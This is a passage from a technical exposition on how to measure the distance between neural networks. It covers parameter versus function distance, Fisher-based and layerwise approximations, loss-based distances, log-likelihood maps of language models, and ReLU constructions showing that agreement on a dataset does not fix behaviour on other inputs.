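These results describe what can happen, but the worst cases might be rare in practice. Benjamin and colleagues measured both distances while training a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The network had four convolutional layers, which detect local patterns in an image, followed by two fully connected layers. They calculated the L2 function distance from the output probabilities on images they had not used for training.

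They first trained the network from three random starting points on 5,000 photographs. After each epoch, a full pass through the training images, they saved the parameters and the outputs. The three sets of parameters started far apart and moved further apart. But the functions started at nearly the same point, followed almost the same path early in training, and separated only later. All three networks fitted their training images perfectly and classified about half of the test images correctly.

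They then compared the two distances between consecutive training steps, between consecutive epochs, and from the starting point. In all three comparisons, a parameter change of a given size changed the function more in early epochs than in later ones. The ratio of function distance to parameter distance fell during training and levelled off around the same time as the test error, near epoch 60.

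Both the parameters and the function kept changing after epoch 60, even though the ratio was steady. They moved away from the starting point more slowly, but the changes between successive steps and epochs remained large. The function a network computes can therefore keep changing while its test error stays level.

The correlation between parameter distance and function distance depended on the interval over which they were measured. Measured from the starting point, the two distances rose together, though the relationship changed during training. Between successive steps, they were correlated late in training but less so early, when the network was learning fastest. Between successive epochs, the correlation was negative for most of training, so epochs with larger parameter changes tended to have smaller changes in function.

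Benjamin and colleagues checked whether these patterns came from the training method. They removed batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network, and then also weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero. Both changes altered the sizes of the distances, but the ratio between parameter distance and function distance still changed considerably during training. A convolutional network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, showed similar trends, with most of its movement in function space occurring within the first epoch.

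They also tested a training rule that penalises changes in the function at each step. With a simple network on MNIST, the function almost stopped changing after the test error levelled off, while the parameters continued to drift. Under ordinary training, the function kept changing too.

A few hundred images were usually enough to estimate the function distance, although the distance between successive epochs needed nearly 1,000. These small samples are enough, even though the space of functions has infinitely many dimensions, because the distance is a single average. The error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of inputs, however many parameters the networks have.

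Those experiments used small networks and followed each one through its own training. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, compared separate runs. They trained an image classifier for some number of steps, made two copies, and finished training the copies with different random data orders. The later they made the copies, the closer the two copies' final parameters were to each other. But the number of images on which the copies disagreed stayed about the same for most networks and most copying times.

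Parameter distance and functional distance did fall together in some networks from which Frankle and colleagues had removed most of the weights. In one case, copies made at the start of training disagreed on about 1,100 of 10,000 test images, and copies made after 1,000 steps disagreed on about 350. Higher accuracy explains only part of this fall, because disagreements also fell from 50 to 21 per cent of the maximum their error rates allowed. The copies made later were also closer in parameters, though still far from identical. Parameter distance can therefore give some information about behaviour, but no fixed rate converts one distance into the other.

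### Weighting each change by its effect

Since equal parameter changes can have very different effects, an obvious improvement is to weight each change by how much it alters the outputs. For small changes, calculus supplies the weights. Let D be the average squared difference or the average KL divergence between a trained network with parameters θ and a copy with parameters θ + Δ. When Δ = 0, D is zero, which is its smallest possible value, so its slope there is also zero. The first term that matters is quadratic:

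D ≈ ½ Δᵀ G Δ.

G is a matrix, with one row and one column for each parameter, that measures how sharply D curves upwards as the parameters change. If D is the average KL divergence, G is the Fisher information matrix. Its diagonal entries are large for parameters that strongly affect the output probabilities, and its off-diagonal entries describe how the effects of each pair of parameters combine. Because D is an average over inputs, G depends on the input distribution.

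For example, suppose a forecaster has one parameter, the log-odds of rain. The Fisher matrix is the single number p(1 − p), where p is the probability of rain. It is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.0099 at p = 0.99. The same small step in the parameter therefore produces about 25 times as much KL divergence between the old and new forecasts at p = 0.5 as at p = 0.99.

Benjamin and colleagues show that, under this approximation, penalising the KL divergence between successive steps leads to the natural gradient. This training rule takes smaller steps in directions that affect the outputs more. The full matrix is too large to store for most networks, because a million parameters would give it a trillion entries. Elastic weight consolidation, a method for training a network on new tasks while preserving its performance on old ones, keeps only the diagonal. It penalises changes to the parameters that mattered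 most for earlier tasks.

The alternative is to store some old examples and measure the function distance on them directly. Benjamin and colleagues tried this with 1,024 stored examples on a sequence of eight handwritten-digit tasks, each with the pixels shuffled differently. Penalising changes in the network's outputs on the stored examples preserved accuracy on the first task better than either elastic weight consolidation or retraining on the same examples. Synaptic intelligence, another method that weights parameter changes, did better still.

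The quadratic approximation is reliable only for small changes. If the forecaster at even odds raises the log-odds by 0.1, the approximation gives 0.00125 nats, which is almost exact. For an increase of 10, it gives 12.5 nats, while the true KL divergence is 4.3.

The approximation is worse under rescaling. In the two-unit network, changing the first unit's weights from 1 and 2 to 1,000 and 0.002 has no effect on the function, because the weights multiply each other and their product is still 2. The approximation adds the separate effects of the two changes, so at x = 1 it predicts that the output will rise by 2·999 − 1·1.998, or about 1,996.

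Dhawan, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Parametric Approximations of Neural Network Function Space Distance*, found that even the exact quadratic approximation performed poorly in several cases where a network learned tasks in sequence. Storing a more complete version of the matrix would therefore not have solved the problem.

### Changes that multiply through the layers

Bernstein, Vahdat and colleagues (2020), in *On the distance between two neural networks and the stability of learning*, start from the fact that layers act one after another. For a network that multiplies its input by two numbers, a and b, changing them by Δa and Δb changes the output by a proportion of at most

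(1 + |Δa|/|a|)·(1 + |Δb|/|b|) − 1.

If both numbers change by 1 per cent, the limit is 2.01 per cent. With L layers that each change by 1 per cent, the limit is 1.01ᴸ − 1, which is 17 per cent for 16 layers and 170 per cent for 100. Changes of 10 per cent per layer give a limit of 21 per cent for two layers and 359 per cent for 16. The quadratic approximation does not account for this growth.

They prove a similar bound for networks with full weight matrices, but it includes an extra factor that depends on how unevenly the matrices stretch their inputs and can grow exponentially with depth. If each matrix stretches some directions twice as much as others, the factor for 16 layers can be 4¹⁶, or about 4 billion, which makes the bound as uninformative as one based on a large Lipschitz constant. The theorem also does not cover ReLU networks.

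Deep relative trust, the measure that Bernstein and colleagues propose, drops the extra factor and keeps the product:

(1 + ‖ΔW₁‖/‖W₁‖) · … · (1 + ‖ΔW_L‖/‖W_L‖) − 1,

where ‖W₁‖ is the size of the first layer's weights and ‖ΔW₁‖ is the size of the change to them. They use this as a limit on how much the gradient of the loss changes after a training step, and describe it as a modelling assumption because they have not proved it.

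To test the idea, they trained networks with 2 and 16 layers on handwritten digits, and changed every layer by the same proportion at ten points during training. The loss and its gradient grew roughly exponentially with the size of the change in the 16-layer network, and much more slowly in the 2-layer network. This supports the dependence on depth, although the experiment measured the loss and its gradient, not the distance between outputs.

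Deep relative trust is useful for deciding how large a training step can safely be. It is less suited to comparing two finished networks, because it is calculated from parameters alone. Its value is enormous after a rescaling by 1,000 that leaves the function unchanged.

### Estimating the distance after discarding the data

Measuring function distance directly avoids these problems but needs inputs, and people cannot always keep the training data. Dhawan and colleagues developed the Linearized Activation Function Trick, which estimates the average difference over the training set from a short summary of that set.

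In a ReLU network, each hidden unit either passes its value along (on) or outputs zero (off). To compare two networks, the method records which units of the first network are on for each input, then runs the second network with its own weights but the first network's on/off pattern. For a fixed pattern, each output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, so it is easy to average. Unlike the quadratic approximation, this calculation still multiplies the weights of successive layers.

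In the rescaled two-unit network, the same units are on as before, so the method correctly estimates a distance of zero. It makes errors when a unit is on in one network and off in the other. If someone swaps the two units, for instance, the method applies each unit's pattern to the wrong unit. At x = 0.5 it gives an output of 1.5 for the second network, although both networks output 1. The method therefore works best when the second network was derived from the first, so that their units still correspond.

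Two further approximations allow the data to be discarded. The first treats each unit as randomly on or off, independently of the others, with a probability equal to the share of training inputs for which it was on. The second replaces the training inputs with their averages and covariances, which describe how the input values vary together. The method can then use these probabilities, averages and covariances to calculate an expected squared difference between the outputs in a single pass through the network.

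Dhawan and colleagues compared the estimates with the true distance over the training set for pairs of networks trained with different settings. The estimates were consistently closer to the true distance than those from a linear approximation in the parameters. The version of the method without the random on–off step also ranked the distances more accurately than the linear approximation, and its advantage grew as the networks got deeper.

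The method also helped networks stay accurate on old tasks. On a sequence of handwritten-digit tasks, average accuracy was 99.6 per cent, compared with 63.1 per cent for elastic weight consolidation. On a harder sequence of photograph tasks, a version that keeps a separate summary for each class reached 77.8 per cent, compared with 71.6 per cent for elastic weight consolidation and 77.6 per cent for the best earlier method that stores examples.

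The summary can take more memory than the examples it replaces, because the number of covariances grows with the square of the number of input values. Dhawan and colleagues calculated how much memory a version without the random on–off step would need compared with typical methods that store examples. It would need 98.6 per cent less with 50 classes, 1,000 input values and 250 stored examples, but 44 per cent more with 10 classes, 3,000 input values and 200 stored examples.

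## Using the loss on a dataset as a distance

The distances so far compare two networks' outputs with each other. The loss compares one network's outputs with the correct answers, and is usually already available from training. To compare two networks using the loss, we can subtract one average loss from the other, compute one network's loss with the other's outputs in place of the correct answers, or compare their losses on each example. These measures are easy to confuse, but they behave very differently.

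### Subtracting the average losses

The risk difference between two networks f and g is |R(f) − R(g)|, where R is the empirical risk on a fixed dataset. It is symmetric, is zero from any network to itself, and obeys the triangle inequality, because it is the distance between two points on a number line. It can also be zero for two different networks, so it is a pseudometric rather than a metric.

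The risk difference is a much weaker measure than the L2 function distance or the disagreement rate, because it can be zero even when the networks give different outputs on the dataset itself. Suppose two classifiers label ten inputs as 0 or 1, and one is wrong only on the third input and the other only on the seventh. Both have an error rate of 10 per cent, so their risk difference is 0. But they disagree on the third and seventh inputs, so their disagreement rate is 20 per cent.

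When two classifiers make more errors, they can disagree on more inputs and still have a risk difference of 0. For example, if one is wrong on the first five of ten inputs and the other on the last five, they disagree on all ten. There are 1,024 ways to label ten inputs, but the risk difference groups them only by number of errors, which gives eleven groups. The group with five errors contains 252 labellings.

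*PAC-Bayes Beyond Parameter Space* (Honavar, Keshri and colleagues, 2026) proves that networks with the same predictive behaviour have the same empirical risk and the same expected risk. Two networks with different risks on the dataset must therefore behave differently on it, but equal risks do not show that they behave alike.

Klabunde and colleagues report that comparing performance scores is a popular way to judge whether two models are similar, but warn that a single number per model hides finer differences. Those differences may not matter for model selection. Someone choosing between two spam filters may only want the one that makes fewer mistakes, and if all mistakes are equally bad, the risk difference is the right quantity to use. But it is a poor guide to whether replacing one filter with the other will change which messages reach the inbox.

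The same problem arises in research on loss landscapes. A loss landscape plots the average loss on a dataset, or empirical risk, against the network's parameters, so parameters with low loss lie in valleys. Moving along a flat valley floor leaves the average loss unchanged, but the loss may rise on some examples and fall on others.

### The loss as a distance to the labels

Knowing that two networks both have a low loss is more informative than knowing that their losses are equal, because the loss is closely related to a distance between a network and the labels. For example, a classifier's error rate is the rate at which it disagrees with the correct labels. Wu and colleagues make the same point for a whole input distribution, where the distance between a classifier and the true classifier equals its generalisation error, the probability of a mistake on a new input.

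For squared loss, write the empirical risk on N examples with targets y₁, …, y_N as

R(f) = (1/N) · Σ |f(xᵢ) − yᵢ|².

This is the formula for the squared L2 function distance, with the targets in place of a second network's outputs. The root of the empirical risk, √R(f), is therefore the distance from the network's outputs to the labels. The outputs of f, the outputs of g and the labels are three points, and the triangle inequality applies to them. Going from f to g by way of the labels gives

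d₂(f, g) ≤ √R(f) + √R(g).

Going from f to the labels by way of g gives √R(f) ≤ d₂(f, g) + √R(g), and the same holds with f and g exchanged. Together,

|√R(f) − √R(g)| ≤ d₂(f, g) ≤ √R(f) + √R(g).

If both networks have a risk of 0.01, each is 0.1 from the labels, so they are at most 0.2 apart on the data. They are exactly 0.2 apart if one network's outputs are always 0.1 too high and the other's are always 0.1 too low. If both have a risk of 1, they can be anywhere from 0 to 2 apart. The risks are equal in both cases, but only the low risk guarantees that the networks are close on the data. When the risks differ, the networks must be at least some distance apart. With risks of 0.01 and 0.25, that distance is between 0.4 and 0.6.

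Where the distance falls between these limits depends on whether the networks make the same mistakes. Expanding the square gives

d₂(f, g)² = R(f) + R(g) − 2C,

where C is the average product of the two networks' errors. If the errors are unrelated, C is near zero, and two networks with a risk of 0.01 are about 0.14 apart. If the errors are identical, C is 0.01 and the distance is zero. The two risks alone do not determine C.

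Two networks with high loss can still be forced to agree in one situation, when the labels are noisy and both networks are close to the lowest achievable loss. Suppose the same input appears 100 times in a dataset, with the label 1 in 70 cases and 0 in the other 30. A network that outputs q for this input has an average loss of 0.21 + (q − 0.7)², which is never below 0.21. If two networks each have a loss of 0.22, both outputs are within 0.1 of 0.7, so they differ by at most 0.2. The general bound allows a difference of up to 0.94. This argument requires knowing the lowest achievable loss, which we rarely know when most inputs appear only once.

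Many classifiers train on a different loss, −ln p, where p is the probability they give to the correct label. A low loss again implies that two networks agree on the dataset. Since −ln p is at least 1 − p, a network with an average loss of 0.01 nats gives wrong labels a total probability of at most 0.01 on average. The average total variation between two such networks is therefore at most 0.02. The KL divergence between them can still be infinite, because one network may give zero probability to a wrong label to which the other gives a small positive probability.

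For language models, this bound is usually too loose to be useful. Text is unpredictable, so even a good model has a substantial loss per token. If two models each have a loss of 2 nats per token, the bound on the total variation distance between them is 4, but that distance can never exceed 1.

### Replacing the labels with a network's outputs

We can avoid the detour through the labels by making one of the networks the target. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, define the behavioural loss of parameters θ, relative to a reference network with parameters θ*, as

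L_B(θ) = (1/N) · Σ |f_θ(xᵢ) − f_θ*(xᵢ)|².

This is the square of the L2 function distance on the dataset. It is zero only if the two networks give the same outputs on every input in the dataset, which is a stricter requirement than having the same loss. If the first of the ten-input classifiers is the reference, the other has a behavioural loss of 0.2. The formula does not use labels, so anyone with suitable inputs and a reference network can calculate the behavioural loss.

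Without the square root, the behavioural loss is symmetric but violates the triangle inequality, so it is not a pseudometric. It does satisfy a weaker inequality, in which the loss between two networks is at most twice the sum of their losses to any third network. *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2022) states this for squared loss. Three networks that always output 0, 1 and 2 reach the limit, since their squared distances satisfy 4 = 2·(1 + 1). *Adaptation Algorithm and Theory Based on Generalized Discrepancy* (2014) proves a general version for powers of a distance. For squares, the inequality holds because the square of an average is never more than the average of the squares.

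This matters when someone changes a network in stages. Suppose an engineer compresses a model three times, and each version has a behavioural loss of 0.01 relative to the one before. The square root of each loss is 0.1, so the square root of the loss between the original and the final version is at most 0.3. The final version can therefore have a behavioural loss of up to 0.09 relative to the original, although the three losses sum to only 0.03.

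Bushnaq and colleagues treat the squared difference as one of several possible losses. They require only that the loss is never negative and is zero exactly when the outputs match. They suggest that KL divergence, which is not symmetric, may suit language models better.

### What singular learning theory gains

Bushnaq and colleagues introduced the behavioural loss to count the parameters that affect what a network computes. They started from singular learning theory, Sumio Watanabe's mathematical account of models in which many parameter settings compute the same function. Near a minimum of the loss, the parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum value occupy a volume V(ε). As ε shrinks, this volume shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, where the exponent λ is called the local learning coefficient.

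With a single parameter w and a loss of w², the settings with a loss below ε run from −√ε to √ε, so λ is 1/2. With a loss of w⁴, the interval shrinks more slowly as ε falls, and λ is 1/4. If the loss doesn't depend on w, the interval doesn't shrink and λ is 0. In a network where each parameter either affects the loss quadratically or not at all, λ is half the number of parameters that affect the loss. *Patterning* (2026) explains that when several solutions have the same loss, Bayesian learning favours the one with the lowest λ.

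A region of equal training loss can contain different functions, so when the coefficient is computed from the ordinary training loss, a parameter may count as free even though changing it changes the outputs. The coefficient is also then defined only at a minimum of that loss, and researchers often want to study networks that have not reached one.

A toy model with one parameter t shows that the training loss can stay constant while a model's outputs change. The model outputs cos t for one input and sin t for another, and the target for both is 0. Its average squared loss is (cos²t + sin²t)/2, which is 0.5 for every t. The training loss therefore doesn't constrain t, and it gives λ = 0. But the outputs are (1, 0) at t = 0 and (0, 1) at t = π/2. The behavioural loss relative to the model at t = 0 is 1 − cos t, which is close to t²/2 for small t, so it gives λ = 1/2 and t counts as one parameter.

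The behavioural loss resolves both difficulties. It is zero only when a network's outputs on the dataset match the reference network's, and the reference network is always at a minimum, however poorly it fits the labels. Because this requirement is stricter, the coefficient for the behavioural loss is never lower than that for the training loss.

A trained network also contains small irregularities that nobody wants to count as part of its function. To allow for these, Bushnaq and colleagues fix ε at a chosen size instead of letting it shrink to zero, and call twice the resulting coefficient the effective parameter count. This count can depend on the choice of ε. In their example, the loss is c²w² + w⁴ for a small number c. With c = 0.1, the two terms are equal at w = 0.1, where the loss is 0.0002. The effective count is 1/2 when ε is well above 0.0002, because the fourth power dominates,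 and 1 when ε is well below it, because the square dominates. How to choose ε is an open problem. One suggestion is to set it near the variation between networks trained with different seeds, so that differences no larger than this count as noise.

Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, use the KL version on Pythia-1B, an open language model with a billion parameters. They study how it learns to close nested brackets. At the end of training it chooses the right closing bracket only 59.5 per cent of the time, so its parameters need not be at a minimum of the loss on this task. They are, however, at an exact minimum of the KL divergence from the model's own predictions.

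Ji and colleagues compared how sharply this loss rises when a component's parameters change with how much removing the component affects the predictions. They did this for 144 components of the model at 154 points in training. Changes in the two quantities between neighbouring points in training had a median rank correlation of 0.51, after adjustment for other factors. Much of that correlation came from a trend shared by the whole model, so it is weaker evidence about what each component does. They also found that the usual way of sampling nearby parameters moves each weight by several times its own size and changes the predictions, so even with the right loss, the samples no longer describe the neighbourhood of the trained network.

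Interpretability researchers also compare against a reference network because they want to explain what a particular network does, including its mistakes. *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (2025) measures squared error or KL divergence from a reference output. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weights of a small language model into simple pieces. They train the pieces so that the model's outputs stay about the same when the pieces an input doesn't need are removed, even if an adversary chooses which of those to remove. If they had required only the same average loss, the pieces could have met that requirement while making different mistakes from the original model.

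### Comparing losses example by example

The third construction still uses the labels, but it compares the networks' losses on each example before averaging. Each network's losses form a list, which can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per example. In the ten-input case, one list has a 1 in third place and the other has a 1 in seventh place, with zeros everywhere else. The risk difference is zero because the two networks have the same average loss, but the average squared difference between the lists is 0.2.

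| Quantity | Ten-input example | Triangle inequality | What zero means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk difference | 0 | Yes | Same average loss |
| Behavioural loss | 0.2 | Only after taking the root | Same output on every example |
| Average squared difference between losses | 0.2 | Only after taking the root | Same loss on every example |

Two networks can have the same loss on every example and still give different outputs. If the correct label is "cat" and one classifier answers "dog" while the other answers "horse", both have a zero-one loss of 1. With squared loss and a target of 0, outputs of 1 and −1 have the same loss. The root of the average squared difference in loss is therefore a pseudometric even if we consider only the outputs on the dataset, because it can be zero when those outputs differ.

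*Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (Oyama et al., 2025) uses such lists to compare 1,018 language models on 10,000 passages from the Pile, a public collection of text. The passages average 972 bytes. Each model's list, called its log-likelihood vector, contains the logarithm of the probability the model gives to each passage, which is minus the model's loss on that passage.

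The average squared difference between two such vectors splits exactly into two parts:

average of (difference)² = variance of the differences + (risk difference)².

Here the risk is the average loss per passage. Oyama and colleagues drop the risk difference and keep the variance. They prove that, for two models p and q that are both close to the distribution the passages come from,

2·KL(p ‖ q) ≈ variance of log p(x) − log q(x) over the passages x.

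In the simplest case, the passages come from p itself. Let Δ(x) = log p(x) − log q(x), so that the KL divergence is the average of Δ. Since q(x) = p(x)·e^(−Δ(x)) and q's probabilities sum to 1, the average of e^(−Δ) is 1. For small Δ, e^(−Δ) is approximately 1 − Δ + Δ²/2, so the average of Δ must be about half the average of Δ². The square of the average of Δ is then negligible, so the average of Δ² is nearly the variance of Δ, and the KL divergence is about half that variance.

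The result does not depend on the models' average losses, which are the numbers people usually compare. Suppose it rains on half of all days, and one forecaster always gives a 55 per cent chance of rain while another always gives 45 per cent. Their average losses are equal because they err by the same amount in opposite directions, but the difference in their log-likelihoods is +0.2007 on rainy days and −0.2007 on dry ones. Half the variance of this difference is 0.0201, which matches the KL divergence between the forecasts to four decimal places. The approximation is poor when the forecasts are far apart. For forecasts of 90 and 10 per cent, it gives 2.41 nats, while the true value is 1.76.

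The method scales well because each model processes the passages only once. The 1,018 models form more than half a million pairs, but calculating their distances from the stored lists takes little compute. On the resulting map, models from the same family tend to lie close together. Oyama and colleagues also used models' positions to predict their average scores on six benchmarks, and the predicted and actual scores had a correlation of 0.976. They caution that closely related models may have appeared in both the training and the test data, which would make the prediction easier.

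The approximation is harder to check, because nobody can sum over all possible texts. For two versions of Llama 2, Oyama and colleagues calculated exact KL divergences token by token and compared them with the distances between lists of token log-likelihoods, finding a correlation of 0.893 across passages. For whole passages, they compared 287 models and found that the distances had a correlation of 0.904 with another estimate of the KL divergence, rather than its exact value. These results support using the distances to rank pairs of models, but are weaker evidence that the amounts are right.

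*Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (Kishino, Takase and colleagues, 2025) uses the method to indicate roughly what counts as a large distance, reporting estimated KL divergences in bits per byte of text. Copies of a small Pythia model trained with different seeds were about 0.1 apart. The median was 0.40 between a model and its fine-tuned version, 0.95 between random models of the same type, and 2.2 between random models of any type. The last figure deserves caution because the approximation requires the models to be close to each other, and 2.2 is large compared with the roughly 0.71 bits of information per byte in the passages themselves.

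Kishino and colleagues also found that, late in training, the parameters of Pythia models kept drifting long after the probabilities had largely settled. With ten times as many steps, the squared distance between parameters grew roughly tenfold, while the estimated KL divergence grew by a factor of only about 1.6 for a typical model.

All these distances depend on which passages are used. Kishino and colleagues got very similar results with different random samples from the Pile, but did not test other kinds of text. Oyama and colleagues see this dependence as partly an advantage, since someone interested in programming models can add more code to separate them better. A model that saw the passages during training may have an unusually low average loss. Removing the risk difference reduces how much this affects the map, provided the models remain close to one another.

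People mostly use language models to answer prompts, so a later version of the method replaces passages with pairs of a prompt and a response. In *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors*, Oyama, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) record the log-probability that each of 552 models assigns to a fixed response given its prompt. Under similar assumptions, half the variance of the differences between two models' log-probabilities approximates the KL divergence between their response distributions, averaged over prompts. The method also places the same model with two different prompts on one map. Repeating the prompt and adding "Let's think step by step" each shifted the models in a consistent direction, and doing both shifted them by roughly the sum of the two shifts. *Domain Mixture Design via Log-Likelihood Differences for Aligning Language Models* (2026)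 uses log-likelihood vectors to choose how much of each kind of text to include in training so that a model moves towards a target model.

### The loss kernel compares inputs

Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025), in *The Loss Kernel*, use a similar calculation to compare inputs instead of networks. They start with one trained network, randomly sample many slightly altered copies that still have a low training loss, and record the loss of every copy on every input. The loss kernel is the covariance between the losses on two inputs as the parameters vary. In a table with one row per copy and one column per input, it compares columns, whereas a log-likelihood map would compare rows.

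If a network's losses on two inputs tend to rise and fall together as its parameters vary, the network probably relies on the same parameters for both. Adam and colleagues tested this on a small network trained to add and divide whole numbers modulo 97 (keeping only the remainder after division by 97). The 10,000 inputs separated into a cluster of additions, a cluster of divisions, and a small group of divisions with a numerator of zero. In an image classifier, the same method separated animals from objects and grouped dogs, birds and insects within the animals.

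To draw these maps, Adam and colleagues use 1 minus the correlation between two inputs' losses as a distance. A small value means that one network treats two images alike, so it does not measure how far apart two networks are.

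## Why zero distance on a dataset leaves other inputs undetermined

The L2 function distance, the disagreement rate and the behavioural loss follow different rules, but all of them compare networks on a chosen set of inputs. The argument that no such comparison can settle behaviour on other inputs has two premises:

1. A distance calculated on a probe set depends only on the networks' outputs on that set.
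2. Some of the networks under consideration give the same outputs on the probe set and different outputs elsewhere.

It follows that the distance is zero for some pairs of networks that behave differently elsewhere, which is why it is only a pseudometric.

The first premise is true by definition, whether the distance uses squared error or KL divergence, an average or a maximum. Losses also depend on the labels, but those are the same for both networks. The second premise needs a proof because it is false for some classes of function. For example, two straight lines that agree at two inputs agree everywhere. The second premise is true for ReLU networks, and the proof needs only three hidden units.

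### Three extra units

Suppose a dataset contains the inputs −1, 0, 1 and 2. Write ReLU(z) for max(0, z), and let

b(x) = ReLU(x − 1.2) − 2·ReLU(x − 1.5) + ReLU(x − 1.8).

Below 1.2 all three units are off, so b is zero. Between 1.2 and 1.5 only the first unit is on, and b rises with slope 1 to a height of 0.3. Between 1.5 and 1.8 the second unit is also on, so the slope is 1 − 2 = −1 and b falls back to zero. Above 1.8 all three units are on and the slope is 1 − 2 + 1 = 0, so b stays at zero. At x = 2 the three terms are 0.8, −1 and 0.2, which sum to zero.

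The function b is therefore zero at all four data points and 0.3 at x = 1.5. If we multiply it by 100 and add it to any network that takes one number as input, the output at 1.5 rises by 30. The outputs on the dataset stay the same, and so does the training loss, whatever the loss function and the labels. A network with several hidden layers needs one more unit in each later hidden layer to carry b to the output. ReLU leaves b unchanged in these units because b is never negative.

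The same construction works for any finite dataset and any number of input values. For any input outside the dataset, we can always choose a direction along which its position differs from that of every data point, because each data point rules out only a flat slice of the possible directions, and finitely many slices cannot fill the space. We can then use three units to make a bump along that direction, centred on the new input and narrow enough to miss all the data, and choose its height to give the network any output we like at the new input. A held-out test set doesn't prevent this, because the training and test inputs together are still finite in number.

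This proves that such networks exist. Whether ordinary training produces them is a separate question, which only experiments can answer.

### Counting the free directions

The bump adds units to a network, but people often compare networks of one fixed design. The second premise can hold there too. Grigsby, Lindsey and colleagues (2022), in *Functional Dimension of Feedfoward ReLU Neural Networks*, work through a network with one input, two hidden units, one output and seven parameters. It computes

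f(x) = ReLU( ReLU(2x − 5) + ReLU(4 − x) + 1 ).

The network outputs 6, 5, 4 and 3 on the inputs −1, 0, 1 and 2. Its first hidden unit is off on all four because it switches on only above 2.5. Raising that unit's outgoing weight from 1 to 100 therefore changes none of these outputs, but it raises the output at x = 3 from 3 to 102.

A batch fibre is the set of all parameter settings that give the same outputs on a fixed finite set of inputs. Grigsby and Lindsey (2024), in *On Functional Dimension and Persistent Pseudodimension*, explain how to find its dimension from a matrix of the rates at which each output on the dataset changes with each parameter. The matrix has one row per output and one column per parameter. Its rank, which they call the batch functional dimension, is the largest number of rows that can be chosen so that none is a linear combination of the others. For ReLU networks with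 one output and D parameters, they prove that near almost every parameter setting the batch fibre is a smooth surface of dimension D minus the rank.

For a network with k outputs evaluated on n inputs, the Jacobian of the outputs with respect to the parameters has n·k rows, so its rank is at most n·k. If the network has a million parameters and ten outputs, and the dataset has 50,000 images, the rank is at most 500,000. At least 500,000 independent directions in parameter space therefore leave every output on every image unchanged to first order.

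The rank can also be much lower than the number of rows. In the seven-parameter network, four inputs give four rows, but the rank is only 2. All four inputs lie below 2.5, where the output is v·(w·x + c) + e. Here w, c and v are the second unit's incoming weight, bias and outgoing weight, and e is the final bias. The output's rates of change with respect to w, c, v and e are v·x, v, w·x + c and 1. Each is a straight-line function of x, so any two rows determine the other two. For example, the row for x = 1 is twice the row for x = 0 minus the row for x = −1.

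The network has seven parameters and the rank is 2, so five independent directions leave the four outputs unchanged. Two of them are the rescalings of the hidden units described earlier, which change no output anywhere. The other three change the function only for inputs above 2.5. Two of these alter the first unit's slope and the point where it switches on. The third raises the second unit's bias and lowers the final bias by the same amount, which moves the point where the second unit switches off.

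To separate these two kinds of direction, Grigsby, Lindsey and their co-authors define the functional dimension of a parameter setting as the highest rank that any finite set of inputs can produce. In the example it is 5. Write r for the rank on the dataset and F for the functional dimension. The D parameters then split into

D = r + (F − r) + (D − F),

which is 7 = 2 + 3 + 2 in the example. The last term counts directions that change no output on any input, including the hidden symmetries that Grigsby and colleagues studied in 2023. The middle term is the important one here, because it counts the independent ways to change the function slightly without changing its outputs on the dataset.

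The functional dimension varies across parameter space. At some other settings of the same seven parameters, the network outputs zero up to some point and then rises in a straight line. The position of the bend and the slope fully describe this function, so the functional dimension there is 2, and the other five parameter directions leave the function unchanged.

### Why more data can add nothing

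Adding more inputs below 2.5, even a thousand, would leave the rank at 2, so the inputs would still detect only two kinds of small change in the function. Adding one input between 2.5 and 4 raises the rank to 3, and adding two more above 4 raises it to 5. Five well-placed inputs are therefore enough to detect every small change.

A ReLU network divides its input space into linear regions, and within each region its output is a weighted sum of the input values plus a constant. With n₀ input values, n₀ + 1 points in a region determine the weights and the constant, provided the points don't all lie on one hyperplane. Grigsby and colleagues prove that, for most parameter settings, further points in the same region do not raise the rank. For images of 784 pixels, the 786th image in a region therefore adds no constraint on small changes to the parameters. Under some technical conditions, a set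 with n₀ + 1 such points in every region reaches the full functional dimension, but in practice even counting the regions is hard.

These statements cover parameter changes small enough to keep every data point inside its linear region. A batch fibre can also include parameters far from the starting point, such as those reached by swapping hidden units.

The blog post *Information Loss --> Basin flatness* uses the term "behavior manifold" for a surface of parameters with identical outputs on the training set. Each training example has a family of contour surfaces in parameter space, one for each possible output. If the network has one output, each example removes at most one dimension from the set of parameters that behave alike, so with N parameters and k examples, at least N − k dimensions usually remain.

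The post also describes an exception with three parameters and two examples, where the contours are spheres around two different centres. Two spheres usually meet in a circle, which has the expected 3 − 2 = 1 dimension. At a point on the line through the centres, the spheres only touch, so no other parameter setting gives the same outputs on both examples. Such settings take up no volume, which is why Grigsby and Lindsey's theorem refers to almost every parameter setting.

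According to the post, the rank usually falls below k because the network discards information that distinguishes training inputs. If two inputs produce identical activity at some layer, the rates of change for all parameters after that layer are identical too. A commenter objected that a low rank may only mean that the examples are redundant, and the author asked for a mechanism without lost information. The seven-parameter network provides one, since its second hidden unit outputs 5, 4, 3 and 2 on the four inputs and so still distinguishes them, but the rank is only 2.

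Grigsby and Lindsey point out that the gradient of the training loss is perpendicular to the batch fibre. At any point on the fibre, the gradient therefore has no component along it that would move the parameters towards one function rather than another.

### Finitely many points can determine some functions

For some classes of functions, agreement on a finite dataset does guarantee agreement everywhere. If two polynomials of degree at most d agree at d + 1 distinct inputs, their difference is a polynomial of degree at most d with at least d + 1 zeros, so it must be zero everywhere. For example, a cubic is determined by its values at −1, 0, 1 and 2. A network with a fixed architecture also has a fixed number of parameters, so we might expect a large enough dataset to determine its function too.

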